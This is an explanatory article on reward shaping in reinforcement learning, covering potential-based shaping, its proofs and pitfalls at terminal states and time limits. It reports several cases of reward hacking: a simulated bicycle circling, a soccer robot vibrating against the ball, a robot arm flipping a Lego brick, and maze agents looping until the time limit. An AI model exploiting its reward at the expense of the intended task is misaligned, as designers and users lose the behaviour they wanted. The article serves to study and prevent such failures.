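# Shaped rewards and unintended incentives in reinforcement learning

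## What reward shaping is and how it goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical score called the reward. In many tasks, the reward comes so rarely that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. In reward shaping, designers add rewards for signs of progress, such as getting closer to a goal. This has let agents learn tasks they otherwise could not, but since at least the 1990s it has also produced agents that collect the extra reward and neglect the task.

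### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions it can take. An action moves the agent to a new state. This move, called a transition, may involve chance, so the problem specifies the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Each transition also carries a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

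Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example small enough to work by hand. An agent can step left or right along a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the run.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the action to take, or a probability for each action. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is "shuttle between the first two positions". To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and that number is the return, the sum of the rewards along the run with later rewards counting for less:

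r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full, and an agent that walks straight from the first position to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If γ is 0.9, the same walk has a return of about 70, because the 100 is discounted over three steps.

A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state. Under "always step right" with γ at 0.9, the four positions have values of about 70, 79, 89 and 100. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and a problem can have several such policies. The agent has to learn one from experience, usually without knowing the transition probabilities.

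Reward is easy to confuse with value, which is a forecast of future reward. In Klassen's row, stepping into the third position brings a reward of −1, but the position has a value of 89 because the goal is near. Much of the trouble with shaping starts when a designer gives the agent a position's value as if it were reward.

### Why designers add reward

The task reward is the reward function as the designer first writes it, before adding anything to help learning. It stands in for the intended objective, which is what the designer wants, and may capture that objective imperfectly. The safest task rewards are often sparse, meaning zero except at a few decisive events. In chess, the standard example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. A player protects the queen only because doing so helps to win, so the reward doesn't need a term for the queen. A dense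 reward gives the agent some information at most steps.

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained agent acts more or less at random. Until it succeeds by accident, every policy it tries earns zero reward, so it has no basis for preferring one to another. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to control a simulated robot arm with six joints and three fingers. The agents had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. They never learned the task when the reward was 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise.

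The usual remedy is a shaping term, which is extra reward that the designer adds to the task reward during training. The agent learns from the sum of the two, called the shaped reward. The word "shaping" comes from the psychology of animal training, where a trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behaviour.

Popov and colleagues built their shaping term from stages of a brick-stacking task. A reward of 0.25 for lifting the first brick taught the agents to grasp it, though very slowly. Another 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick made grasping much faster to learn, but the agents then got no further. They learned to stack only when the researchers also rewarded them based on distance, first from the fingers to the brick and then from the held brick to its place on the other one. Agents also learned to stack without shaping, from a reward for success alone, when each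 run started at a random point along an already successful one.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the Lego brick

The best-known early failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Their agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while steering it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20 ...". They saw at once that their reward function encouraged this, because the agent gained reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the other half. Later retellings tend to misreport the circles as smaller or near the goal.

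The same mistake can occur in Klassen's row of positions. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 3 for every step right that stops short of the goal. Such a step now gives a net reward of 2 and a step left still gives −1, so each trip there and back gains 1. Without discounting, an agent can repeat the trip until its total reward exceeds that of any direct walk to the goal. Also subtracting 3 for every step left would remove the gain.

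*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells an example about a soccer robot from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designers rewarded the robot for touching the ball, a reasonable thing to encourage in a soccer player. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, because each vibration could produce another touch and the bonus did not depend on where the ball went.

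The Lego case happened while Popov and colleagues were designing the rewards described above. Their grasping reward was meant to give 0.25 whenever the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they thought was possible only if the arm was holding it. In one version, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The agent found that the easiest way to collect the reward was to flip the brick over without lifting it. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), made the case widely known. It describes the reward as one for the height of the brick's bottom face. The article is right about the reference point, but the reward was a fixed amount for clearing the threshold and did not grow with height.

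Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same design work. Some agents learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. Others kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began and agents lost reward partway through the move.

All of these are cases of exploitation, also known as reward hacking, in which the agent earns more reward through behaviour that serves the intended objective worse. Their causes differ. The flipped brick came from a faulty measurement, since the agent received the grasping reward without grasping anything. The bicycle really was heading for the goal half the time, and the soccer robot really was touching the ball, so the measurements in those cases were sound, but the designers had rewarded a means as if it were an end.

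*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, shows that even a small version of this second mistake can do serious damage. In its example, an agent waits a long time in a resting state, passes through a gateway state with a reward of −1, collects a large prize and returns to rest. If the average wait is 100 steps and the prize is 100, a full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, a little under 1 per step. Any good policy has to visit the gateway, because it leads to the prize. Suppose the designer therefore changes the gateway's reward from −1 to 5, a twentieth of the prize. An agent that stays in the gateway now earns 5 per step, about five times what it would earn by going on to the prize. Under the original reward, that agent gets −1 per step, and no policy does worse.

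Designers now ask language models to write reward functions, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) finds in them the same hazard that appeared in the 1990s. A bonus that an agent can collect at every step favours longer runs and can give the agent a reason to delay finishing the task. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents it from accumulating, but even a single bonus can change which run earns the most reward.

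### What a shaped reward can be asked to preserve

"The shaping is safe" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them may say little about another.

The most modest claim about a shaped reward is that it has the same optimal policies as the task reward, a property called policy invariance. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this property always holds when the shaping term is a difference in potential, where the potential is a number the designer gives each state to indicate how promising it is. The bicycle reward lacked this property, and so does the lopsided bonus in Klassen's row when there is no discounting.

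A stronger condition than policy invariance is that the shaped reward ranks all policies in the same order as the task reward. Suppose three policies have returns of 10, 5 and 1 under the task reward, and a shaping term adds 6 to the last. The returns become 10, 5 and 7. The best policy is still the best, so policy invariance holds, but an agent that learns only the second-best policy will now learn the one that was worst under the task reward. Preserving the whole order prevents this and also guarantees policy invariance. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that potential-based shaping preserves the whole order, and it does so even when the potential is a poor guide to the goal.

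Both of these are properties of the reward, so one can establish them on paper without choosing a learning algorithm. They relate the shaped reward only to the task reward, and establishing them therefore doesn't show that the task reward matched the intended objective.

Users of the system care whether a real agent behaves acceptably after a finite amount of training. That depends on the reward and also on the learner, meaning the algorithm, how it explores, what it can observe and how long it trains. When the robot arm was rewarded for reaching and grasping but not for distance, a finished stack still gave a reward of 1 at every step, compared with 0.25 for holding the brick in the air. Stacking would have earned the most reward, but the agents never got past grasping.

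*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using a trading game whose solution the researchers could calculate. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The shaping term was potential-based, and its potential came from the calculated solution to a version of the game without limits on trading speed. Five agents trained on the original reward and five on the shaped one, in pairs that shared their starting weights and market data. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to conclude that the shaping was useless, but they show that even a well-informed shaping term that preserves the order of policies may not reliably bring the agent to the known answer.

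Part of the explanation is that PPO learns from single-step rewards and from sums over short stretches, not from the return of a whole run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) found in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that a potential-based term can alter these rewards and sums enough to more than double an agent's early deaths in a lava-filled maze.

A flaw in a shaped reward can also go unnoticed when the agent is too weak to exploit it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer intended. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore only limited evidence that the reward is correct.

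## Why potential differences leave the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle could ride in circles at a profit because retreating cost it nothing. Under potential-based shaping, the agent pays back on every retreat what it gained by advancing. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for a transition from s to the next state s′:

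F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The action a does not appear on the right-hand side, so the term depends only on the state the agent left and the state it reached. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any transition probabilities and task reward. The potentials can be almost anything, subject to some conditions on how runs end. A similar result predates the field's interest in shaping. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus published one in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

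### A world with two states

In a simple example, a world has two states, A and B. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other one, and its choice always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9. The task reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in B and 0 otherwise. Staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From A, the best policy is to move to B and stay there, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

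Suppose the designer wants to draw the agent towards B and chooses a potential of 0 for A and 1 for B. The rewards are then:

| Transition | Task reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

An agent that goes from A to B and back gains 0.9 on the first step and loses 1 on the second. The loss is multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9, so the loop's total is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, however often the agent repeats it. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) use this as the intuition for the theorem. In the bicycle and soccer failures, the agent found a cycle that gained reward, so a designer should make sure that the shaping term adds up to zero around every cycle.

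With discounting, that test has to compare looping with staying put for the same number of steps. A loop that starts in B earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, and an agent that stays in B for the same two steps earns −0.1 − 0.09 = −0.19, so looping carries no extra penalty. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the general point that individual steps around a loop can carry a positive shaping reward, but the agent still gains nothing from looping because every policy collects the same total shaping reward in the end.

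### How the potentials cancel

To see why the total is always the same, take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the shaping terms with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice. The agent receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so the two cancel. The same happens to every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and after n steps all that remains of it is

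γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. The shaped return of an endless run therefore equals its task return minus Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

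The word "potential" comes from physics, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave explain in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022). The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two end points, not on the path. Similarly, the total shaping reward over a run depends only on where the run starts and ends and, because of discounting, on its length.

Shaping with a potential lowers every policy's value from a state s by exactly Φ(s). It therefore preserves the differences between policies' values as well as their order, which is a stronger result than the theorem states. From B, a policy that stays is worth 10 under the task reward, and a policy that leaves for good is worth 0. Under the shaped reward they are worth 9 and −1, so the difference is still 10. A policy's regret, which is the return an agent loses by following it instead of the best policy, is also unchanged, so a policy that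 was nearly optimal before shaping is just as nearly optimal afterwards.

Because the cancellation happens within each run, it also doesn't matter how the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rely on this in their maze experiments, where the agent sees only a small patch of the maze. The 1999 theorem concerns policies that know the full state, but the telescoping sum holds for every run either kind of policy can produce, so the guarantee also applies to their agent.

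Klassen presents a different proof, which works one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) to the reward and take it away again from the future value:

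Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ in place of Q. In any state, shaping therefore lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In B, for example, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 8.1 if the agent comes straight back. After shaping, staying is worth 9 and leaving is worth 7.1.

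The same identity suggests an ideal potential, the value of each state under the best policy. In the two-state world, this is 9 for A and 10 for B. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving from A to B or staying in B, −0.9 for staying in A, and −1.9 for leaving B. The right action always gets 0, and each mistake is penalized immediately by the amount of long-run reward it loses, so an agent could find the best policy by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of them may still help. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random one otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps the agent still needs.

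### Why no other term is safe in every task

The theorem has a converse. If a shaping term is not a difference in potential, then for some combination of transition probabilities and task reward, adding it changes which policies are optimal. A designer who knows neither the transition probabilities nor the task reward must therefore use a difference in potential to guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves them unchanged, but the converse covers only added terms.

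Jenner and colleagues give a short proof. If a shaping term is safe for every task reward, it must be safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. With no reward at all, every policy is optimal, so every policy must still be optimal when the shaping term is the only reward. The term therefore cannot depend on the action, because if two actions led to the same next state and one earned more, that action would be better. For the same reason, if two runs start in the same state and some environment lets the agent choose between them, the shaping rewards along both must have the same discounted sum.

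That sum depends only on the starting state, so we can call it −Φ(s). If the first step of a run goes from s to s′, the sum for the whole run is the shaping reward for that step plus γ times the sum from s′ onwards, which gives −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging shows that the shaping reward is a difference in potential, F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In their 1999 version, Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. A designer usually knows more than that. In a grid world, for instance, the designer knows that the agent can reach only neighbouring cells, even without knowing where the walls are or how often a move will fail. The shaping term then has to be safe in fewer environments, and one might hope that this allows other kinds of term.

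Jenner and colleagues show that potential differences are often still the only safe terms when we know which transitions might be possible. They call for a term to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment that uses only transitions from a given list. Their condition is that whenever two different states could follow a state s, the list contains two different actions in s, one that could lead to each. The agent can then choose which of the two states comes next in at least one of these environments, which is all the proof requires. A grid with unknown walls meets the condition, so only potential differences are safe in all such grids.

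Their analysis also shows that if a term preserves the best policy under every task reward, it must preserve the ranking of all policies. Every policy must earn the same amount from such a term, so adding it changes all their returns equally.

### Terms that are safe in one task

The converse guarantees only that, for any given non-potential term, there is some task in which the term does harm, and this need not be the designer's task. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read the converse as a stronger rule that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

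In the two-state world, suppose the designer keeps the reward of 0.9 for moving from A to B but drops the penalties for staying in B and for leaving it. This repeats the bicycle mistake, since each loop now yields a net bonus. An agent that starts in A and shuttles between the states earns 0.9 on every second step, for a discounted return of about 4.7. An agent that moves to B and stays there earns 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But if staying in B is worth only 0.1 per step instead of 1, the return from moving to B and staying there drops to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while shuttling still earns 4.7. The bonus changes the best policy whenever staying in B is worth less than about 0.43 per step.

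A designer who knows the transition probabilities can add another kind of safe term. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's average reward. If an action amounts to tossing a fair coin, the designer can add 1 when it lands heads and subtract 1 when it lands tails. The agent cannot choose the outcome and gains nothing on average, so the value of every policy stays the same. But if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the same change adds an average of 0.2 per toss, and an agent may start tossing the coin just to collect that reward.

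Parr mentions that designers sometimes leave out the discount factor and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the two-state world, moving to B then earns 1 and moving back earns −1 a step later, so each loop from A earns a discounted total of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Moving back and forth is now better than staying in A, although the two are worth the same under the task reward. The best policy stays the same here because staying in B earns much more. In general, this shortcut adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every step, which is a small reward for being in states with a high potential.

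### What has to hold where a run ends

The proof dropped the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) on the grounds that it shrinks to nothing. When it does not, the guarantee can fail.

This can happen when the potentials grow as fast as the discounting shrinks them. Jenner and colleagues describe an endless row of positions, in which an agent starts in the middle and can only walk outwards. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start and everywhere to the left, and 1/0.9, 1/0.9², 1/0.9³ and so on to the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step to the right earns 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 1, and every other step in either direction earns 0. This shaping term has the form of a potential difference, but it amounts to a bonus of 1 for turning right. The problem cannot arise with a fixed potential on a finite set of states, because the potential then has a largest value. If the potential changes during training, its values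 must stay within a fixed limit throughout.

Tasks that end are a far more common source of trouble. The run stops at some state, the leftover stays in the return, and which state it belongs to depends on what the agent did. Suppose an agent stands one step away from two exits. Exit G pays a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. Exit D pays nothing, but the designer has let it keep a potential of 2. If the starting state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the shaped returns are

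- through G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1
- through D: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8

The best policy under the shaped reward is now to take the worthless exit. If D were an ordinary state, the agent would lose the 2 on leaving it, but the run ends at D, so the agent keeps the 2.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a similar example with larger numbers. One exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The wrong exit has the higher shaped return whenever the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The remedy is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state, where a run ends. In the example with G and D, the returns are then 1 and 0, as they should be. Skalse and colleagues include this rule in their definition of a potential. One side effect is that, early in training, an agent can earn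 a positive reward for stepping from a state with a negative potential into even a bad exit.

Giving no shaping reward on the final step can change the best policy. Grześ had suggested doing this in earlier work and explains in the 2017 paper why it fails. Suppose there is a corridor in front of each exit, with a potential of 2 in the corridor to D and 0 in the corridor to G. Entering the corridor to D earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the last step carries no shaping reward, the agent keeps the 1.8, whereas the route through G earns only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the exit has a potential of zero, the last step to D gives a shaping reward of −2, which is −1.8 after discounting and cancels the earlier gain.

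The rule also shows why adding the same amount to every reward is harmless in an endless task but not in one that ends. An extra 1 per step is the shaping term for a potential of −10 in every state, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. It raises every endless return by 10. In a task that ends, the potential at the end has to be zero, so the final step should add 0 + 10 = 10 instead of 1. This makes up for the extra rewards the agent gives up by finishing. If the designer adds only 1 on the final step, the agent has a reason to put off finishing.

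Without discounting, the terminal potentials need only be equal, as Grześ shows, because they then add the same amount to every completed run. Klassen's row of positions is an example, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal. Each step right between positions adds 3 to the reward, each step left subtracts 3, and the shaping adds 9 in total to every run that reaches the goal. Equal potentials are enough only if every policy eventually reaches the end, which is a standard assumption in undiscounted problems. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same potential at the goal would add 0.9ⁿ × 9 to a run of n steps, so shorter runs would gain more from it.

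Time limits leave the same kind of remainder. Researchers usually stop a run after a fixed number of steps, and the agent may then be in any state. Grześ treats that state as terminal for that run, so its potential should be zero there, although it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead leave the potential unchanged and bound the effect. Their limit is 324 steps and their discount factor is 0.99, so the remainder is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04, times the largest potential in absolute value. The difference in return between two policies can change by at most twice that amount. Their potentials range from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and reaching the goal in 20 steps is worth about 0.8, so the effect is small.

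The remainder can become large if the designer raises the potentials. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the return of every completed run by c. A run that hits the time limit loses only about 0.96c, so it gains about 0.04c relative to a completed run. With c at 25, that gain would be almost 1, and hitting the time limit would yield a higher return than reaching the goal. A shorter limit also makes the remainder larger. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks the remainder faster at each step, a limit of 10 steps leaves about 0.35 times the final potential.

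If the limit is part of the task, the potential should be zero at the final state. If the limit is only a convenience of training, the learner can treat the cutoff as an interruption and bootstrap, which means adding its own estimate of what the rest of the run would have been worth. Under the shaped reward, a correct estimate for the last state is its ordinary value minus Φ(sₙ), which cancels the remainder exactly. A designer who does both corrects for the remainder twice, which leaves an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

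## The part of a reward that does not cancel

Few of the bonuses designers use are differences in potential, but most contain one. A bonus for moving towards a goal, for example, resembles a potential-based term without the penalties for moving away. Subtracting the closest potential-based term from such a bonus leaves the non-potential part. The subtracted term cannot affect the ranking of policies, so any incentive the bonus creates must come from the remainder. Jenner and colleagues worked out how to do the subtraction by adapting vector calculus to rewards.

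### Rewards as numbers on arrows

A reinforcement learning problem can be represented as a graph. Each state is a point, and each possible transition is an arrow from one state to the next, with a separate arrow for each action that can cause it. The graph shows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. A potential assigns a number to every point, and a reward function assigns a number to every arrow.

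In ordinary calculus, the gradient of a height map gives the slope at each point. On the graph, the gradient of a potential Φ gives each arrow from s to s′ the number γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based shaping term. A line integral in physics adds up a force along a path. On the graph, it adds up the numbers on the arrows along a run, multiplied by successive powers of γ, to give the return.

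Jenner and colleagues borrow the word "conservative" from physics, where it describes forces such as gravity. They call a reward conservative if all endless runs from the same starting state have the same return, and they prove that a bounded reward is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

Nobody can check every endless run, but there is a local test called the curl. It is the difference in return between two routes of two steps each that start in the same state and end in the same state. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of routes a diamond. In the two-state world, suppose moving from A to B earns a bonus of 1 and every other transition earns nothing. An agent that starts in A can end in A two steps later by staying put, which earns 0, or by visiting B, which earns 1. The curl is 1, so the bonus is not a potential difference. The potential-based term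 with potentials of 0 and 1 earns 0 on both routes, so its curl is 0.

A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond. The converse assumes that any two arrows leaving the same state can each be followed by one more arrow so that the routes meet. An open grid satisfies this, since north then east leads to the same cell as east then north. One can then fill the space between two long runs with diamonds whose curls, suitably discounted, add up to the difference between the runs' returns. The test can miss a problem if the routes stay apart for longer. For example, if a path forks into two one-way corridors, each several rooms long, no two-step routes through different corridors meet. A bonus for taking the left corridor then has zero curl, even though it favours going left.

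### Splitting a reward in two

The curl can reveal that a reward is not a potential difference, but finding the closest potential difference requires a measure of closeness. Jenner and colleagues give every arrow a positive weight w and define the inner product of two rewards R and Q as

⟨R, Q⟩ = sum over all arrows of w × R × Q

When every weight is 1, this is the plain inner product. The size of a reward is the square root of its inner product with itself, and two rewards are perpendicular if their inner product is zero.

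The last piece of the calculus is the divergence, which compares the reward on the arrows leaving a state with the reward on those entering it:

div R(s) = (sum of wR over arrows leaving s) − γ × (sum of wR over arrows entering s)

An arrow from a state to itself counts in both sums. The full definition also divides by a weight for the state, but this division does not affect where the divergence is zero.

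The theorem is that every reward R splits in exactly one way into a gradient and a remainder with zero divergence:

R = R′ + grad Φ, where div R′ = 0 in every state

The two parts are perpendicular. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a positive weight on every possible transition. It holds with or without discounting. The potential itself is also unique if γ is below 1 and every state lies on some loop. Without discounting, several potentials can have the same gradient, because adding the same constant to the potential at every state leaves the gradient unchanged. Infinite state spaces need further conditions.

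The proof is geometric. A reward on a graph with four arrows is a list of four numbers, so it is a point in four-dimensional space. The gradients form a flat surface through the origin, because sums and multiples of gradients are also gradients. The closest gradient to R is the foot of the perpendicular from R to that surface, and R′ is the perpendicular. Divergence is defined so that the inner product of R′ with the gradient of Φ equals minus the inner product of div R′ with Φ. A reward is therefore perpendicular to every gradient exactly when its divergence is zero.

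Since the perpendicular is the shortest line to the surface, R′ is the smallest reward one can get from R by adding potential-based terms. Rewards that differ only by such terms have the same R′, so it can serve as a canonical form for comparing rewards.

For tasks that end, the designer should fix the potential at zero in terminal states and fit it only in the others. This leaves fewer gradients to choose from but does not change the geometry.

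### The bonus for moving from A to B

The two-state world is small enough to calculate the split by hand. The discount factor is 0.9, all four arrows have a weight of 1, and the bonus is again 1 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise. Call the unknown potentials a and b. The gradient is then −0.1a for staying in A, 0.9b − a for moving to B, −0.1b for staying in B and 0.9a − b for moving back. The best potentials minimise the sum of the squared differences between these four numbers and the bonus. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

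1.82a − 1.8b = −1

1.82b − 1.8a = 0.9

The solution is a = −0.2/0.0724, or about −2.76, and b = −0.162/0.0724, or about −2.24. The split is:

| Transition | Bonus | Potential-based part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.2762 | −0.2762 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 0.7486 | 0.2514 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.2238 | −0.2238 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −0.2486 | 0.2486 |

The remainder has zero divergence, as it should. At A, the outgoing arrows add up to −0.2762 + 0.2514 = −0.0248. The incoming arrows add up to −0.2762 + 0.2486 = −0.0276, and multiplying by 0.9 also gives −0.0248. At B, both totals are 0.0248.

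The designer wrote a bonus for going to B, but the remainder rewards oscillating between A and B. It gives about 0.25 for a move in either direction and subtracts 0.28 or 0.22 for staying. The potential-based part contains the average of the bonus over the four arrows, 0.25, which a potential of −2.5 in both states would give at every step. It also contains most of the preference for B over A, which adds reward when the agent moves to B and subtracts it when the agent leaves.

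The returns show that this split leaves the incentives intact. For an agent starting in A, the bonus alone gives a return of 5.26 if the agent shuttles forever, 1 if it moves to B and stays, and 0 if it never moves. The remainder gives 2.50, −1.76 and −2.76. Each return is 2.76 lower, so the differences between the policies are the same.

The individual rewards in the remainder depend on the weights. If the two staying arrows have a weight of 9 instead of 1, the remainder is +0.46 and +0.44 for the moves and only −0.08 and −0.02 for staying. The gaps between policies' returns do not change. Anyone reporting the size of a non-potential part should therefore state the weights, or report the gaps instead.

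In *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) weight each transition by how often the agent's policy makes it. They split the errors in the agent's value predictions, not a reward. Their residual is therefore different from the non-potential part of a reward. It is a diagnostic for learning that measures how poorly a single value per state can explain the data. Their gradient has the form u(s′) − γu(s), with the discount on the state the agent leaves. Such terms do not cancel along a discounted run, so subtracting one from a reward could change the best policy.

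A remainder can also be harmless in a particular environment. The coin toss that adds 1 for heads and subtracts 1 for tails has a non-potential part because the graph shows which transitions are possible but not that the coin is fair. The split therefore shows what could matter, and whether it does depends on the transition probabilities.

### Why bonuses for progress reward going in circles

The bonus for moving from A to B is the simplest example of a common design, which pays for increases in a potential and ignores decreases:

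F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate how much reward this bonus adds over a cycle. When the agent returns to where it started, the potential is back at its original value, so the increases along the way have the same total as the decreases. Call that total G. The bonus rewards the increases and does not penalize the decreases, so the agent earns G, which is half the total movement of the potential in both directions. G is positive on every cycle where the potential varies. In Klassen's row of positions, stepping right and back gives G = 3, and subtracting the two step penalties leaves the net gain of 1.

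A rule that rewards every increase and never penalizes a decrease gives a positive total on these cycles, whatever the size of the rewards, because each cycle contains at least one increase. If the term adds u per unit of increase and subtracts d per unit of decrease, a cycle's total is (u − d)G. This is positive if d is smaller than u, and zero only if the two are equal. If d is larger than u, every cycle loses reward, and the agent has a reason to avoid retreats that it needs, such as walking away from the goal to get around a wall.

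These sums ignore discounting, which makes later rounds of a loop count for less. Even with discounting, the gain from a one-way bonus can exceed the reward for the task. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, so one step straight towards the goal adds about 0.118. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around at each end. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0. For an agent next to the goal after 20 steps, finishing is worth about 1.06, including the last progress bonus, while stepping back and forth until the time limit is worth about 1.8. None of the 20 agents they trained with this bonus learned to reach the goal.

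### What common bonuses leave behind

The same reasoning applies to other terms that designers often add. The incentive each one creates depends on the reward the agent can gain from it without losing it later.

| Added term | What its non-potential part rewards |
|---|---|
| Constant bonus at every step | Nothing in an endless task, long runs in a task that ends |
| Constant cost at every step | Nothing in an endless task, early endings of any kind in a task that ends |
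| Single bonus for reaching a milestone | Routes that pass the milestone, preferably early |
| Penalty for distance from the goal at every step | Time spent near the goal, and early endings of any kind |
| Cost for particular actions | Avoiding those actions, even when they are needed for learning |

In an endless task, a constant added to every reward is itself potential-based, so it leaves no remainder. If the agent can influence when the run ends, the sign of the constant can change which policy is best. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the run. The tasks differ only by a constant of 2 per step, since every reward is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The best policy is never to end the run in the first task and to end it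 at once in the second.

The same bias appears in imitation learning, where the agent earns reward for behaviour that resembles a demonstration. Some formulas for this reward are always positive and others are always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared both kinds with neutral rewards in simple grid worlds. In every environment, agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their runs always lasted until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end a run early. In an environment where runs could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter runs but fewer successes than agents with neutral rewards.

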